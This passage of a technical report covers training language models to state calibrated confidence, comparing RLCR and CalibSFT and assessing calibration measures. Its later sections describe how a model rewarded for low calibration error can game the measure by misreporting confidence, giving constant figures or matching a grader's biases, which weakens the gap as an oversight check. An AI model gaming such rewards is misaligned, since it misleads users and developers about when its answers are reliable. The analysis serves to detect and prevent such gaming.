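Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence figures that the model writes. Dai and Wang found that models use few of the available values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* found that, before training, fewer than 5 percent of the confidence figures from three open models were below 0.5, and that the models gave high figures to wrong answers too. If a model writes a low figure 5 percent of the time, about two thirds of all groups of eight attempts contain no low figure. Those groups give the model no sign that a low figure would have earned a higher reward.

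The researchers prove more generally that training pushes a model toward or away from a confidence value at most in proportion to how often the model already uses that value. In their experiment, RLCR lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B during training but didn't improve its AUROC. The model mainly shifted between a few values it used often until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on one set of math problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower.

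Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The original model attempts each problem 50 times. If 40 attempts succeed, the correct ones get a target confidence of 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.4, so the average target over all 50 is 0.8, the same as the success rate. The researchers then pick equal numbers of examples for each target value, since 61 percent of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1. The model learns confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from the correct ones, so it doesn't learn to copy mistakes.

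| Training | Math accuracy | Math ECE | Math AUROC | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.73 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.82 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.86 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.71 |

CalibSFT lowered average ECE for all five calibration rewards tested, both on math and elsewhere. CalibSFT without subsequent reinforcement learning also improved calibration, but its AUROC outside math was 0.61, below the untrained model's 0.66. Even with the best combination, calibration error was about twice as high outside math as on math.

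### What the trained confidence tracks

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) offer one explanation for the larger errors in other domains in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They used supervised training to teach ten open-weight models to predict, before answering, their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without reasoning. The true accuracy on a question was the probability that the original model assigned to the correct option.

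The researchers compared the predictions with that accuracy and with *output consistency*, which measures how strongly a model favors one option, right or wrong. If a model gives 95 percent probability to one wrong option out of four and splits the rest evenly, its accuracy on the question is about 0.02, but its consistency is 0.82.

Before training, stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training data. On arithmetic, where the test questions were very similar to the training questions, the models learned to predict their accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics absent from the training data, however, its confidence correlated more with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model gave high confidence to many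 questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong option.

The predictions of models trained on arithmetic also began to follow consistency when the test moved to science or medicine. Over 38,581 test questions, the predictions moved closer to consistency as the questions became less like the training data. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns how well it does on familiar kinds of question, much as an outside observer would, and elsewhere relies on how sure it is. Consistency is still useful because consistent answers are right more often, but it can't reveal an error that the model makes consistently. Ding found the same weakness in agreement among repeated samples.

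These results may not carry over fully to RLCR. The models were small, and after training they could only predict accuracy, not answer questions. A model that reasons before it states its confidence might detect some errors that these models couldn't.

### Calibration measures that reward misreporting

ECE is the figure most papers report, but a model rewarded directly for a low ECE can achieve it by making its confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. In the worked example at the start of this report, giving every answer the average confidence of 0.83 would lower the ECE from 0.07 to 0.05, but it would also lower the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.50.

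Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, call a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting them. They found that the usual calibration measures fail this test, and give an example with events in groups of three. The first event in each group is a coin flip, the second never happens and the third always does. An honest forecaster says 0.5, 0 and 1, and is penalized when chance makes the coin flips come out slightly uneven. A dishonest one can cancel out the unevenness by also saying 0.5 for the second event when the coin flip comes up 1, and for the third event when it comes up 0. Exactly half of the 0.5 forecasts then come true, and the measured error is zero.

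A forecaster can also get a lower ECE by misreporting without knowing any earlier outcomes. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) considers events with true probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who always says 0.5 uses one of the ten standard bins, while an honest forecaster uses four. With 1,000 events, chance alone gives the forecaster who always says 0.5 an ECE of about 0.013 and the honest one about 0.025.

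Hartline and colleagues offer a truthful alternative, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). It picks a random cutoff between 0 and 1 and divides the answers into those below it and those at or above it. It then adds up confidence minus outcome in each group, squares the two totals, adds them together and divides by the square of the number of answers. The ATB is the average over all cutoffs:

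$$\text{ATB} = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{n^2}\left[\Bigl(\sum_{p_i < t}(p_i - y_i)\Bigr)^2 + \Bigl(\sum_{p_i \ge t}(p_i - y_i)\Bigr)^2\right]dt$$

In the worked example, the totals are +60 at 0.95, zero at 0.70 and −10 at 0.50. A cutoff between 0.50 and 0.95 separates the two nonzero totals and gives 60² + 10² = 3,700. Any other cutoff puts all the answers in one group and gives 50² = 2,500. The weighted average of these two results is 3,040, and dividing by a million gives an ATB of 0.0030. A perfectly calibrated model with the same confidence figures would average about 0.0001.

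The ATB is truthful because chance adds the same amount to it on average, whatever the forecaster reports. The variance of a sum of independent outcomes is the sum of their variances, so the total is the same however the cutoff divides the outcomes. With the ECE, chance adds more when the answers are spread over more bins.

A truthful calibration measure is still a weak training reward, because it gives a forecaster little reason to be informative. In the example with probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, the expected ATB over 1,000 events is 0.00024 for the honest forecaster and 0.00025 for one who always says 0.5, a difference too small to show up reliably in a single test. The Brier score gives a stronger incentive because it also rewards discrimination. RLCR also scores each answer separately, so a model can't use a later answer to offset bad luck on an earlier one.

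People who act on forecasts may also want a guarantee that following them is never much worse than relying on the long-run average. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) proves that, in the worst case, no measure can combine this guarantee with truthfulness and low penalties for accurate forecasts. The conflict arises because decisions change abruptly at a threshold, so a tiny change in a forecast can have a large effect. It mostly disappears if the true probabilities vary slightly at random, as they probably do in most practical settings.

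### Whether a trained gap can still serve as a monitor

A small calibration gap is more informative if nobody trained the model to have one. If an ordinary model has a gap of 0.02, a developer has some reason to think that its confidence depends on how likely each answer is to be correct, and may hold up on other questions. Training on calibration can produce a small gap in any way the reward allows. The model may have learned to recognize its errors, but it may also have learned to give wrong answers with zero confidence, to state the same confidence for every answer, or to repeat its past accuracy on familiar topics. Any of these can produce a small gap on questions like those in training.

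A proper scoring rule with enough reward for accuracy removes the incentive for the first two tricks. A developer can also check for them, because deliberate errors lower accuracy and a constant figure lowers the AUROC to 0.50. The gap still validly measures the model's calibration on the test questions. If a model reports 80 percent confidence on fresh questions from its training domain and gets 80 percent of them right, users can rely on that figure for such questions, however the model learned to report it. Training mainly makes the gap a weaker guide to the model's calibration on different questions.

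The grader used to measure the gap also needs to be independent of the one used in training. A model that trains on a grader's verdicts learns to predict what that grader will accept. If a model's answers are right half the time, the grader that accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones will accept 60 percent of them, so the best report under RLCR is 0.60. The gap is zero when measured with the same grader, but the true gap is +0.10. Tan and colleagues also list this kind of error as a limitation of training on automatic verdicts. An audit by people, or by a grader with different weaknesses, could reveal it.

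Tests in unseen domains keep much of their value. RLCR's ECE was 0.03 in its training domain but 0.21 elsewhere, a difference that only tests in the other domains could reveal. Those tests also showed that the training had improved calibration beyond its own domain, since the error there had been 0.40 before training. But a domain stays unseen only if the developer doesn't use it to make choices. If a team trains twenty versions and releases the one with the smallest gap on a held-out set of medical questions, that gap will tend to understate the version's true gap on such questions, partly because luck helped it get selected. The team then needs another set, which played no part in training or selection, to measure the released version's gap.

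A second measure of confidence that wasn't part of the reward, such as agreement among repeated samples, can serve as a partial check. If stated confidence is much higher than agreement, something is probably wrong. If the two match, both may still be wrong, because trained confidence seems to follow agreement on unfamiliar questions.

This matters most for drift, because users bring new topics after launch and their questions gradually become less like the training data. If the results of Yax and colleagues hold for deployed models, confidence will follow accuracy less closely on these questions, and the calibration gap can grow even though the model hasn't changed. A developer who trained on calibration therefore can't assume the gap will stay as small as it was at launch, and still needs a regular supply of labeled answers to new questions.
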